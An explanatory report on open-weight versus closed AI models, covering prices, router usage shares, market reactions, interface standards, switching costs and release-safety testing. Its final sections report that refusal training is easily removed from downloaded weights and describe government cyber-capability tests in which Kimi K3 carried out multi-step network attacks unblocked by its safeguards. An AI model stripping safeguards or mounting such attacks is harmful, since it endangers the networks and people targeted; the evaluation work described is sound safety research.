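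Kimi K3 shows that an open model near the frontier need not be cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by Marco Taboga of the Bank of Italy, compares what it cost to run the whole Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with each model in July 2026:

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of running the index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | $10 / $50 | $5,631 |
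| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | $5 / $30 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | $3 / $15 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 (closed) | $2 / $6 | $640 |

Kimi K3's token prices were 30% of Fable 5's, but running the index on K3 cost 43% as much as on Fable 5. K3 generated about 130 million output tokens, roughly twice the median for other models. Grok 4.5, a closed model, was the cheapest of the five, so a low price doesn't require open weights. Moonshot set K3's launch price before publishing the weights, when it was the only seller, so that price doesn't show what K3 would have cost if other hosts had competed to offer it.

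### How much people use open models

OpenRouter provides the best public record of which models people choose. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through it, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. The data showed which model handled each request and how many tokens it used, but not the text. Closed models from outside China averaged 70% of weekly tokens, Chinese open models 13.0% and other open models 13.7%. Open models had reached about a third of tokens by the end of the period, and the researchers thought their share had settled at roughly 30%.

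In the week of 20 July 2026, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 23% of OpenRouter's tokens, down from 62% in January. Some of the other 77% went to closed models from other developers. According to Uren's account of the House report, 60% of token requests from the United States in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* also gives 60%, but for Chinese models' share of business usage, so the two figures don't confirm each other.

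| Measure | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models from outside China, OpenRouter tokens | November 2024 to November 2025 | 70% on average |
| Closed models of four US labs, OpenRouter tokens | Week of 20 July 2026 | 23% |
| Open-weight models, US requests on OpenRouter | August 2026 | 60% |
| Open-weight models, tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway | August 2026 | 56% |
| Chinese labs, OpenRouter tokens | Latest week as of 3 December 2026 | 73% |
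| US models, visits to AI model websites | August 2025 | About 93% |
| US models, app downloads | Third quarter of 2026 | 81% |

The Vercel figure comes from *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026), which also reports that the average price per token on Vercel fell by 23.2%. Vercel is a separate gateway for developers, so the shift to open models also happened outside OpenRouter.

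The last two rows seem to cover a different market. RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* counted visits to large language model websites, and the app figure is from a Lowy Institute analysis cited in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026). Most chatbot users never use a router. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and companies also buy closed models directly from developers and clouds. Routers attract programmers who have already made it easy to switch models and who probably care more about price than other customers do.

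Router data also omits much of the use of open models. It excludes models that companies run on their own machines, so the committees warn that it could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. It also excludes customers who go directly to a host. Fireworks, one such host, processes 40 trillion tokens a day, or 280 trillion a week, almost five times OpenRouter's total for the week of 20 July. The true share of open models is therefore unknown, although their growth among developers who can switch easily is well established.

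Token shares also overstate how much money goes to open models. In mid-2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, while open models cost $0.23. At those prices, open models with 60% of the tokens would account for 16% of the spending.

Use of open models has become more concentrated. In late 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, no model accounted for more than 25% of open-model tokens. A year later, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 100 trillion tokens in a week, more than the next nine models combined. DeepSeek still has less power over prices than it would as the only seller, because dozens of other hosts sell the model and keep the revenue from their own customers. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 200 times what DeepSeek reportedly took in from January to July.

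### The savings that buyers left unclaimed

In 2025 the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue asked why customers were still paying for closed models when open ones cost so much less. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports their main results, which are based on OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of tokens, although open models reached about 90% of their performance. The study estimated that moving work to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the global AI economy. Its average price difference is given as sixfold, but the prices of $1.86 for closed models and 23 cents for open ones differ about eightfold.

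Most of the estimated $25 billion in savings would come from customers outside OpenRouter. At $1.63 saved per million tokens, reaching that total would take about 15 quadrillion tokens a year, some 40 times OpenRouter's rate in January 2026. The estimate therefore depends on whether other customers could save in the same way.

An open model with 90% of a closed model's performance does not necessarily provide 90% of its value. Suppose a task takes 100,000 tokens, and the closed model succeeds 80% of the time and the open one 72%. The open model saves 16 cents per task but fails eight more times in every hundred, so the closed model is cheaper once a failure costs more than about $2. Customers probably did save money by using open models to sort documents, but many may have been right to pay more for closed models when a professional had to check and repair the work.

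Part of the saving would also have been a transfer from the closed labs to their customers rather than a gain to the economy as a whole. Customers later received some of it. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, which its chief executive says saves millions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. The rapid shift on OpenRouter in 2026 suggests that habit and the effort of switching had kept some customers from changing models even though they could have saved money.

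### Why closed developers' revenue kept growing

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), which cites the company's share prospectus. About 80% of that came from metered use, which cheap open models threaten most directly. Among businesses that use the payment company Ramp, the share paying Anthropic rose from 16.6% to 44.8% in the year to October.

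The simplest explanation is that the whole market grew. On OpenRouter, the four leading American labs' closed models handled almost 40 times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January 2025, even though their share had fallen by nearly two-thirds. Spending can also grow while prices fall. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, OpenRouter's average price per paid token fell by 83%. Buying about six times as many tokens would have kept spending level, but customers bought 44 times as many, and spending rose 7.6-fold. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the Victorian economist who argued that more efficient engines would increase coal use.

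Customers also buy more than a model. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, combines a model with a harness built for programming. Cloutier and colleagues credit this combination for Anthropic's growth, and say the company has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since Claude Code's general release in May 2025. A large business may also want guarantees about uptime, data handling and legal liability. Publishing a model's weights doesn't give competitors the harness or these guarantees.

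The growth appears to have slowed. Token spending by Ramp's customers rose 42% in July but only 1.5% across August and September, although they kept using more tokens. Their spending on Anthropic's tokens fell 13% in September. Total spending reached a new peak in October, but it was only 1.65% higher than in September. The data cover only three months and one company's customers, and they don't show whether open models, price cuts or weaker demand caused the slowdown. If usage stops growing enough to make up for lower token prices, Anthropic has more to lose than a company that sells flat subscriptions.

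### What investors thought would happen

Taboga compared share prices around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. He measured the change in closing price from the first day of each window to the last, without adjusting for movements in the wider market.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
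| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | n/a | −35.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | n/a | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | n/a | −1.8% |

R1 came with claims of very cheap training, so investors sold shares in the companies that supply computing power. K3 came with no such claims, and two other Chinese developers of open models suffered the largest losses. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the best open model until K3 arrived. Taboga argues that a new open release most threatens companies that sell little besides models, while those with clouds, devices or large customer bases are better protected.

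The evidence fits that argument but can't prove it. Both windows fell in earnings season, and the second also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Alibaba's small loss may show that its other businesses protect it, or that models are too small a part of the company to move its shares. The futures for OpenAI and Anthropic traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where prices may be unreliable. Investors also judged R1 badly at first, as Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between the quarters ending in April 2025 and April 2026.

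*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, by the economist Daniel Björkegren, looks at bonds instead. An earlier study had found that the interest rates on long-term American government bonds fell around the release of leading AI models, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren added open releases, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open models between late 2022 and 2025, and followed bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Because many of these windows overlap, he estimated

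daily change in yield = μ + Σ αₛ + error

where μ is the average daily trend and each αₛ is the typical effect of being s days from a release. When a day falls in several windows, the sum includes an effect for each. Adding up the αₛ gives the total movement around a typical release.

Median yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones. The gap between the two was the most precisely estimated result. Neither a model's distance from the frontier nor whether an open model was Chinese made a meaningful difference.

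Investors may have expected companies to borrow more to build machines for open models, or expected the gains from open AI to spread more widely. The study can't distinguish these explanations, and it assumes release dates are unrelated to other financial news. Its results for technology shares are too noisy to show whether open releases hurt closed developers. Neither study gives strong evidence about who will hold market power.

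### Where market power moves

When one part of a product becomes cheap, companies that control the other parts can often earn more. Free server software in the 1990s helped build the commercial internet, which increased demand for paid databases and later for cloud computing. Amazon built a cloud business partly on free software that other people had written. With open models, the companies in a similar position are those that sell chips, run data centres or control how customers find and reach models.

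Nvidia has the strongest of these positions because it is the main supplier of chips. Large clouds have another because they already hold their customers' data and contracts. Independent hosts such as Fireworks are in a weaker position because their customers can leave easily.

Companies that route requests to model hosts could become more powerful than the hosts. When a customer hasn't chosen a host, the router can decide which one receives the request. According to Mozilla, the payments company Stripe agreed on 19 August 2026 to buy one such router, OpenRouter. A router that also handled billing for most small AI companies would be harder to leave than one that only forwarded requests.

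Nvidia has also agreed to buy the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Developers could publish their models elsewhere, but the site's owner influences which models visitors see first, which hosts the site recommends and which chips the standard software supports best. Nvidia would have reason to favour its own chips and models. Competing chip makers are more at risk than model developers, because the developers' models bring visitors to the site.

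Competition authorities have seen open models as a possible source of competition, but with reservations. In June 2023, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned that companies might open their technology to attract users and close it later. In July 2024, FTC staff wrote that open-weight models could encourage innovation, lower costs and widen choice. That same month, the Commission, the US Justice Department, the European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority jointly warned that a few companies could control chips, computing power, data and expertise. The British authority had reported in April 2024 on more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same large technology companies.

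Meta and Alibaba have since closed their flagship models, as the warning about developers closing models later described. The concern about chips and computing power has also held up well, because cheap open models increase demand for both. A merger review that looked only at competition between models could miss the markets where competition is weakest.

### Who gets access

Chinese developers supply most of the open models that people download. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in November and December 2025 came from Chinese labs or built on their work, according to longform.social. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, since one company may download a model hundreds of times automatically while another downloads it once and serves millions of people.

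In Mozilla's survey, more developers used open models than closed ones in every region except South America and Western Europe. Across the regions with reliable samples, 25% to 29% of developers named infrastructure costs as a difficulty, but two other difficulties varied more. Security and compliance worried 39% of developers in South Asia and 18% in Greater China, and a lack of specialised support troubled 31% in South Asia and 16% in North America.

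Open models give some groups tools that no company was likely to sell them. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. Neither group needs a model near the frontier, so both would keep these benefits even if the best open models fell further behind.

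The House committees worry about the dominance of Chinese models, fearing that American companies will come to depend on them as telephone companies once depended on Huawei's equipment. The comparison fits products built closely around one model much better than it fits a company that can change models in an afternoon.

Scientists have the clearest need for open weights. According to Michaelov and colleagues, researchers can use a closed model to show that some behaviour is possible, or to propose a solution that they can check independently, such as a mathematical proof. But its changing versions and hidden components make measurements and comparisons unreliable. To study the mechanisms inside a model, researchers need at least the weights, and sometimes the training data and code.

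Text alone may not be enough to evaluate a model. For example, a hospital testing a model for diagnosis needs to know how confident the model is, and most methods for estimating this use the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. Researchers with the weights can calculate those probabilities directly. If a closed model returns only text, they can ask it for a percentage, but that number may not match the probability the model assigns.

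Researchers who can download an open model may still be unable to afford the machines to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. At an illustrative $48 an hour, renting a suitable machine for two weeks would cost about $16,000, which a well-funded laboratory could afford but most students could not. Buying access from a host is far cheaper and is enough for many experiments on what a model writes. But hosts don't normally let customers inspect the calculations inside a model, so researchers with small budgets have to study those in smaller models and can't be sure that the largest ones work the same way.

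## Technical standards and the cost of switching models

A cheaper model is useful to a customer only if it works with the customer's existing software. When programs can send the same requests to any model, buyers can switch quickly and a new developer can compete for their business immediately. If every model needs its own software, the leading developer can keep its customers even after a better model is available. Shared benchmarks help buyers compare models, but technical standards determine how much it costs to switch.

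A customer has no financial reason to leave the leader, L, for a follower, F, as long as

p(L) − p(F) ≤ Q + S/T

where the p's are monthly prices, Q is the monthly value of L's better quality, S is the one-off cost of switching and T is the number of months over which the customer spreads that cost. If switching costs $24,000 and the customer spreads it over a year, L can charge $2,000 a month more than F for a model that is no better. If a common standard cuts the cost of switching to $3,000, L can charge only $250 more.

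### When a leader gains from compatibility

Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro (1985) set out the classic analysis in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*. In their model, a customer is willing to pay r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product is worth to that customer on its own and v(y) is the extra value of belonging to a network of expected size y. For two compatible products, y counts the users of both, but if they are incompatible, it counts only the users of the product the customer buys.

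Suppose v(y) is √y dollars, with y in thousands, and that the leader has 80,000 users and the follower 20,000. Without compatibility, the network adds $8.94 to the value of the leader's product and $4.47 to the follower's. Compatibility raises both figures to $10, which eliminates the leader's $4.47 advantage. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or strong reputations therefore tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to favour it.

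A market leader can still gain from a common standard if the market grows enough. Suppose it serves 80 of 100 customers and makes a profit of $10 from each. If a standard cuts its share to 60% and its profit per customer to $8, its total profit rises only if the market grows by more than two-thirds. The leader has more reason to accept a standard if it also sells something the standard doesn't cover.

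Network effects for language models come mostly from software. A request format becomes more useful as more programs can send requests in it and more hosts can answer them.

### Weight files and serving software

Developers used to publish weights in formats based on Python's "pickle", which could also contain program code, so opening a downloaded model could run malicious commands. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes the replacement, safetensors. Each file starts with a header of at most 100 megabytes describing the blocks of weights, followed by the raw numbers. A program can read individual weights without loading the whole file. Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face's site.

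On 8 April 2026, Hugging Face transferred the project's trademark, code repository and governance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software. Two Hugging Face employees still lead the project day to day.

The other common format, GGUF, comes from llama.cpp, a program for running compressed models on ordinary computers. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, recalls that Georgi Gerganov wrote the first version of llama.cpp in an evening in March 2023 to run a model on a MacBook. His company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face in February 2026. According to gihyo.jp's *llama.cpp開発を牽引してきたggml.aiがHugging Faceに合流* (2026), the project remains open-source and community-led, and Hugging Face provides long-term resources.

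Fortune (2026) also reports a worry that Nvidia will use Hugging Face to favour its own hardware. This worry applies more to GGUF than to safetensors, because GGUF's main developers work for Hugging Face. But file formats do little to lock customers in, because anyone may copy llama.cpp's code and develop it separately, and converting weights between formats is routine.

Serving software loads the weights, groups requests from many users and returns the answers. vLLM, one of the two leading programs for large machines, belongs to the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. The other, SGLang, grew out of LMSYS, the academic group that created Chatbot Arena. In April, the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) listed the PyTorch Foundation's projects, and SGLang was not among them.

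These programs matter to chip makers too, because even a good model will run slowly on a chip that the software supports poorly. The PyTorch Foundation announced in September 2026 that Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and the Chinese chip maker Cambricon had joined. If Chinese companies can get the common software to support their chips well, developers who cannot get Nvidia's best processors will have less code to rewrite.

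### Request formats

A request to a model contains the conversation so far, the tools the model may use and settings such as the maximum length of the answer. Many hosts copy OpenAI's Chat Completions format for these requests. According to Modular, which makes software for running models, a customer can then replace OpenAI's model with an open one, often without changing the application's code.

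OpenAI has a newer format, Responses, and Anthropic has its own, Messages. SGLang servers accept both Messages and OpenAI-style requests by default. Hosts and gateways (programs that relay requests to models) have to translate formats they don't support directly, and translation can lose information. When the gateway LiteLLM translates an Anthropic request into Chat Completions, it drops the instructions about which text to cache and only approximates some other settings. It can now forward the original request to servers that accept it. According to Anthropic, its own layer for OpenAI-style requests did not return Claude's detailed reasoning in October 2025, so customers who wanted it had to use Messages.

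OpenAI and Anthropic each control their original formats. Open Responses aims to turn OpenAI's newer format into a shared specification. It has a stable core, lets providers add their own features, and includes tests that hosts can run to check their interfaces. Its listed backers include OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, Hugging Face and OpenRouter, but not Anthropic or Google. One commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) called building an open standard on OpenAI's interface "slightly ironic, but practical", because they saw fragmentation as the greater danger.

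The company behind a format can still force others to follow its changes. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, originally accepted both OpenAI formats, Chat Completions and Responses. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Custom Model Providers*, reports that OpenAI removed support for Chat Completions in February 2026, so every outside host must now offer Responses to work with Codex. OpenAI's guide still mentioned Chat Completions providers in May, so a team should test its host before relying on either account.

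### Connections to tools

Agents need access to databases, calendars, code repositories and other tools. With a shared standard, each agent program and each tool needs only one implementation, so connecting 10 programs to 50 tools takes 60 implementations instead of as many as 500 separate connectors. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as such a standard in 2024. A year later, there were more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, which make tools available to models, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted MCP by then.

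Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the new Agentic AI Foundation, also part of the Linux Foundation, on 9 December 2025. The Stack reports that eight large companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each paid $350,000 for influence over the foundation's strategy, budget and choice of new projects. MCP's rules give maintainers' positions to individuals and reserve none for companies, so the payments did not buy votes on the protocol itself.

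Anthropic's staff nevertheless retain considerable power. The two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers who steer the specification. Only they can propose changes to the governance rules, though those changes need approval from two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and from the Linux Foundation's legal entity for the project. One Lead Maintainer, David Soria Parra, co-created MCP at Anthropic. The other, Den Delimarsky, was an Anthropic employee when he took the role in April, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement. The same announcement named an Amazon engineer as a Core Maintainer. A rival that disliked a decision could copy the specification and develop its own version, but it would have to persuade thousands of tool makers to adopt it.

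Even a neutral standard costs money to follow when it changes. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the version dated 28 July 2026 as a break with the earlier protocol. Previously, a program opened a session that the tool's server had to remember, which was awkward for a service spread over many machines. The new version removes sessions. According to Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, it also comes with a policy for retiring old features, which should make later changes easier to plan for.

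### Agent programs that accept rival models

Codex is easy to use with other companies' models. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* shows how to connect it to Mistral or Amazon Bedrock, and users can run it with an open model on their own computer by setting a single option.

Anthropic's Claude Code also works with other models through a gateway, but Anthropic says it doesn't support this use. It says any gateway with a supported format will work, but warns that each Claude Code release adds features and that some will break if the gateway doesn't forward them. A team that uses Claude Code with an open model therefore relies on outsiders to keep up with Anthropic's changes.

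Developers of open models have good reason to make them work in these programs. Business Standard reports that Amazon built Ergo to work with Codex, Claude Code, its own tool Kiro and the open-source OpenCode.

### A switch from Claude to an open model

Suppose a software team uses Claude Code with Claude and wants to try an open-weight model on its own server. vLLM's *Claude Code* guide gives the steps:

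1. The team starts vLLM with the new model, turns on tool calling and selects the parser that recognises how this model writes its tool calls. It also gives the model a short name without a slash, because Claude Code can't handle names that contain one.
2. It changes the address to which Claude Code sends requests and enters a placeholder where the password would go.
3. Claude Code asks for different Claude models for different jobs, so the team assigns the new model's name to all three tiers: Opus, Sonnet and Haiku.
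4. It sends a simple prompt to test the connection, then a task that requires tools.

The test may also miss a problem that makes long jobs very slow. vLLM can reuse its calculations for the beginning of a prompt only if that beginning is identical each time, and Claude Code began inserting a string there that changes with every request. Versions of vLLM after 0.17.1 correct for this automatically, but on older ones the team has to turn the string off. Otherwise the server reprocesses the whole record of the agent's work at every step.

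The connection might take an hour to set up, but much of what made the old system work doesn't move with it.

| Part of the system | What carries over | What the team has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Request format | Messages, tool descriptions and basic settings | Caching and reasoning settings |
| Tools | MCP servers and their permissions | Tests that the new model calls them correctly |
| Prompts | The text | Wording and examples tuned to Claude |
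| Stored context | Visible conversations and project files | Caches, hidden reasoning and anything stored only with the old provider |
| Safety filters | The written policy | The filters themselves, and their thresholds |
| Fine-tuning | The company's own training examples | The training |
| Agent performance | The company's test tasks | All the measurements |

Support for reasoning settings is often missing. OGX's *Claude Code Integration*, the guide to another gateway, lists no support for Claude Code's "thinking" feature on vLLM, Ollama or Fireworks. The new model may also divide text into tokens differently. If it produces 15% more tokens from the same files, the bill rises by 15% at the same price per token, and less of the project fits within its context limit.

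Closed developers often run separate filters on requests and answers, so a company that serves its own model has to supply its own filters. A company that switches models also can't carry over its fine-tuning, because it can't download a fine-tuned closed model, and small add-on weights trained for one open model won't work on another. It can train the new model on the same examples, but if the old model wrote them, that model's developer may prohibit this in its terms.

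Whether switching saves money depends mostly on quality. Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per task, against Amazon's $1.41 for Ergo. Ergo saves $2.59 per task but, going by the AI SWE scores, fails about 20 more tasks in every hundred. If each failure costs more than $13, the team loses money by switching to Ergo, even if the switch itself is easy.

If a failure costs only $5, the net saving is about $1.60 per task. Three weeks of an engineer's time at $80 an hour, plus a trial of 400 tasks, would cost roughly $10,200. A team with 2,000 tasks a month would recover that in a little over three months. The team's success rates could differ from Amazon's because its tasks and agent program are different.

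### Are models now interchangeable?

Technical integration is becoming a minor obstacle to switching models. In Mozilla's survey, only 18% of developers named integration with existing systems as a difficulty with open models, far fewer than named computing costs. The rapid move to open models on OpenRouter in 2026 shows that many customers can switch when they have a financial reason to.

But a common interface makes two models interchangeable only if both can do the work. In Amazon's tables, 13 open and closed models score between 78.7 and 90.8 on GDPval-AA 1.0, a test of professional tasks. For such work, a buyer could reasonably choose on price. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work at a computer's command line, the same models score between 0.2 and 70.2, with Ergo at 21.3 and Opus 5.5 at 61.2. Standards have made models nearly interchangeable for work that many of them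 do well, but not for the hardest tasks.

Critics of the leading laboratories argue that closed developers set the standards and then build lock-in on top of them. Closed developers did design the main request formats and MCP, and one company's decision can force hosts to change their software, as happened with Codex. They have much less control over the lower layers, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic controls the main weight formats or serving programs. Two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, offer Anthropic's request format even though Anthropic supports only Claude in Claude Code.

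The evidence is better for lock-in through products and prices. FriendliAI, which sells access to competing models and so has an interest in the complaint, reports that on 4 April Anthropic stopped letting customers use their Claude subscriptions in other companies' agent programs. Customers then had to pay the normal price per token to use Claude in those programs. Still, a subscription that works only in the developer's own program gives customers a reason to stay that a shared request format would not remove. Conversations and settings stored with the developer have a similar effect.

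Katz and Shapiro's analysis helps explain why a company can be open at one layer and restrictive at another. When Anthropic published MCP, it had far fewer users than OpenAI and stood to gain from tools that worked with every model. In programming agents, where Claude Code has been a great commercial success, Anthropic has less reason to help customers use rival models. OpenAI supports rival models in Codex, perhaps because it wants to win programmers from Claude Code. Two companies are too few to confirm the theory, but the examples suggest that a developer may support open standards less once it leads a market.

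### Formal standards and who bears their cost

Most of the standards above are conventions that spread because developers found them useful. Governments usually rely on formal standards, which a recognised body adopts through a set procedure. Hardly any formal AI standards cover how software connects to a model. IETF's *Multi-Provider Inference API* (2026) proposes a common format for requests to several providers, but it is only an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit and which lapses after six months unless renewed. It also starts from OpenAI's Responses format, which it calls a de facto standard.

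The main formal standards concern how organisations manage AI. The international bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It requires an organisation to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and keep records. Outside auditors can certify compliance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and added guidance on generative AI in July 2024. Both NIST documents are voluntary, and neither leads to certification.

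European harmonised standards have more legal force than ISO/IEC 42001. Once the European Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal duties it covers. ISO/IEC 42001 does not give companies this presumption. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the EU's AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025, and the two bodies then aimed to have the main standards available by the end of 2026.

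Following such standards costs small companies a larger share of their sales, whether or not their models are open. A management system that costs $500,000 a year would take about 0.4% of DeepSeek's annual sales at their early 2026 rate, but 10% for a start-up with annual sales of $5 million.

Standards that require monitoring after release are harder for open developers to meet. A closed developer can correct its model for every customer, but a developer that publishes weights can't see most of how the model is used or make anyone install a new version. The companies that deploy the model then have to do much of the work, and they may lack the information about its training that an auditor wants.

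Openness can also reduce the total cost, because everyone who downloads a release has the same weights. If 30 hospitals each spent $50,000 testing one model's general performance, together they would spend $1.5 million, whereas one published evaluation might cost $200,000. Each hospital would still need to test the model with its own records, software and staff.

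## Deciding whether a model's weights are safe to publish

If a developer overlooks a model's dangerous ability and publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them gets that ability. Before publishing, the developer therefore has to estimate how much the model would add to what people who want to misuse it can already do, and how fast their targets could protect themselves.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

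In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both companies said they were adding safeguards to their commercial models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks. A developer that has published its weights can't do this, because it can delete the files from its own site but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded them. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out after release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate widely.

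The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that hosts know which models they run, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. But a person who wants to avoid monitoring can use private machines, though this is harder with the largest models. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's configuration for serving Kimi K3 lists at least 64 processors. Needing that many would stop most amateurs, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

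Developers train most models to refuse some harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often remove this training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute. The filters and account bans that closed developers rely on don't come with the weights. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by training it for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change. Some models refuse few requests even before anyone modifies them. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

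Because a developer can publish later but can't take a release back, it can make sense to delay for testing even when the model is probably harmless. The delay is worthwhile if

s · q · H > d · B

where q is the chance that publication would do serious net harm, H is the size of that harm, s is the chance that testing reveals it in time, d is the delay in months and B is the benefit lost each month. Suppose the model would bring its users $20 million a month and testing takes three months, so the delay costs $60 million. If there is a 2% chance of a $10 billion harm and the tests would catch half of such cases, the delay is worth $100 million. If they would catch only a quarter, it is worth $50 million and the developer might as well publish at once. The case for waiting therefore depends on how good the tests are.

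### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which a release increases the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and existing technology, such as web search, already allow. Their method, which adapts threat modelling from computer security, has six steps:

1. **Threat.** Name the attacker, the target and the harm. "Cyberattack" is too broad to test, but "a criminal with modest skills takes over a small company's network" is specific enough.
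2. **Existing means.** Establish how well the attacker could do this without the new model.
3. **Existing defences.** Establish what already stops such attacks or limits the damage.
4. **Added harm.** Look for evidence of how much more damage the attacker could do with the new model, given those defences.
5. **Ease of defence.** Ask how quickly and cheaply the targets could protect themselves against the addition.
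6. **Uncertainty.** State the assumptions, so that people who disagree can see which step they disagree about.

For a single threat, the added harm in step 4 is

(N₁ · p₁ − N₀ · p₀) · D

where N is the number of attempted attacks, p is the share that succeed and D is the average damage. The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the world without and with the release. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, for a total of $10 million. If a release raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 6%, damage rises to $18 million. But if defenders use the same model to find their own weak points and the success rate falls to 3%, damage falls to $9 million. A release can therefore help attackers and still reduce harm. Much of the argument about open models is over which of these cases is closer to the truth.

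Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse in 2024 and found that most studies hadn't shown whether open models added any risk. For example, they criticised work on biological weapons that never compared a model's help with what a web search would provide. They judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, partly because society had experience with earlier tools. The models they considered were much weaker than those of 2026.

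### The test applied to cyberattack

The best public evidence concerns an attacker who already has some access to a company's network and directs a model to take over the rest. AISI simulates this with "The Last Ones", a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI and the US government's CAISI tested Kimi K3 on this and on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. The figures below are from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

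| | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading US models (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average steps completed | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure those models' full capabilities. Ordinary customers would get less help, so the table overstates what attackers could already obtain from closed models. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't block the work. Kimi K3 completed six more steps on average than GLM-5.2, which was already public, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

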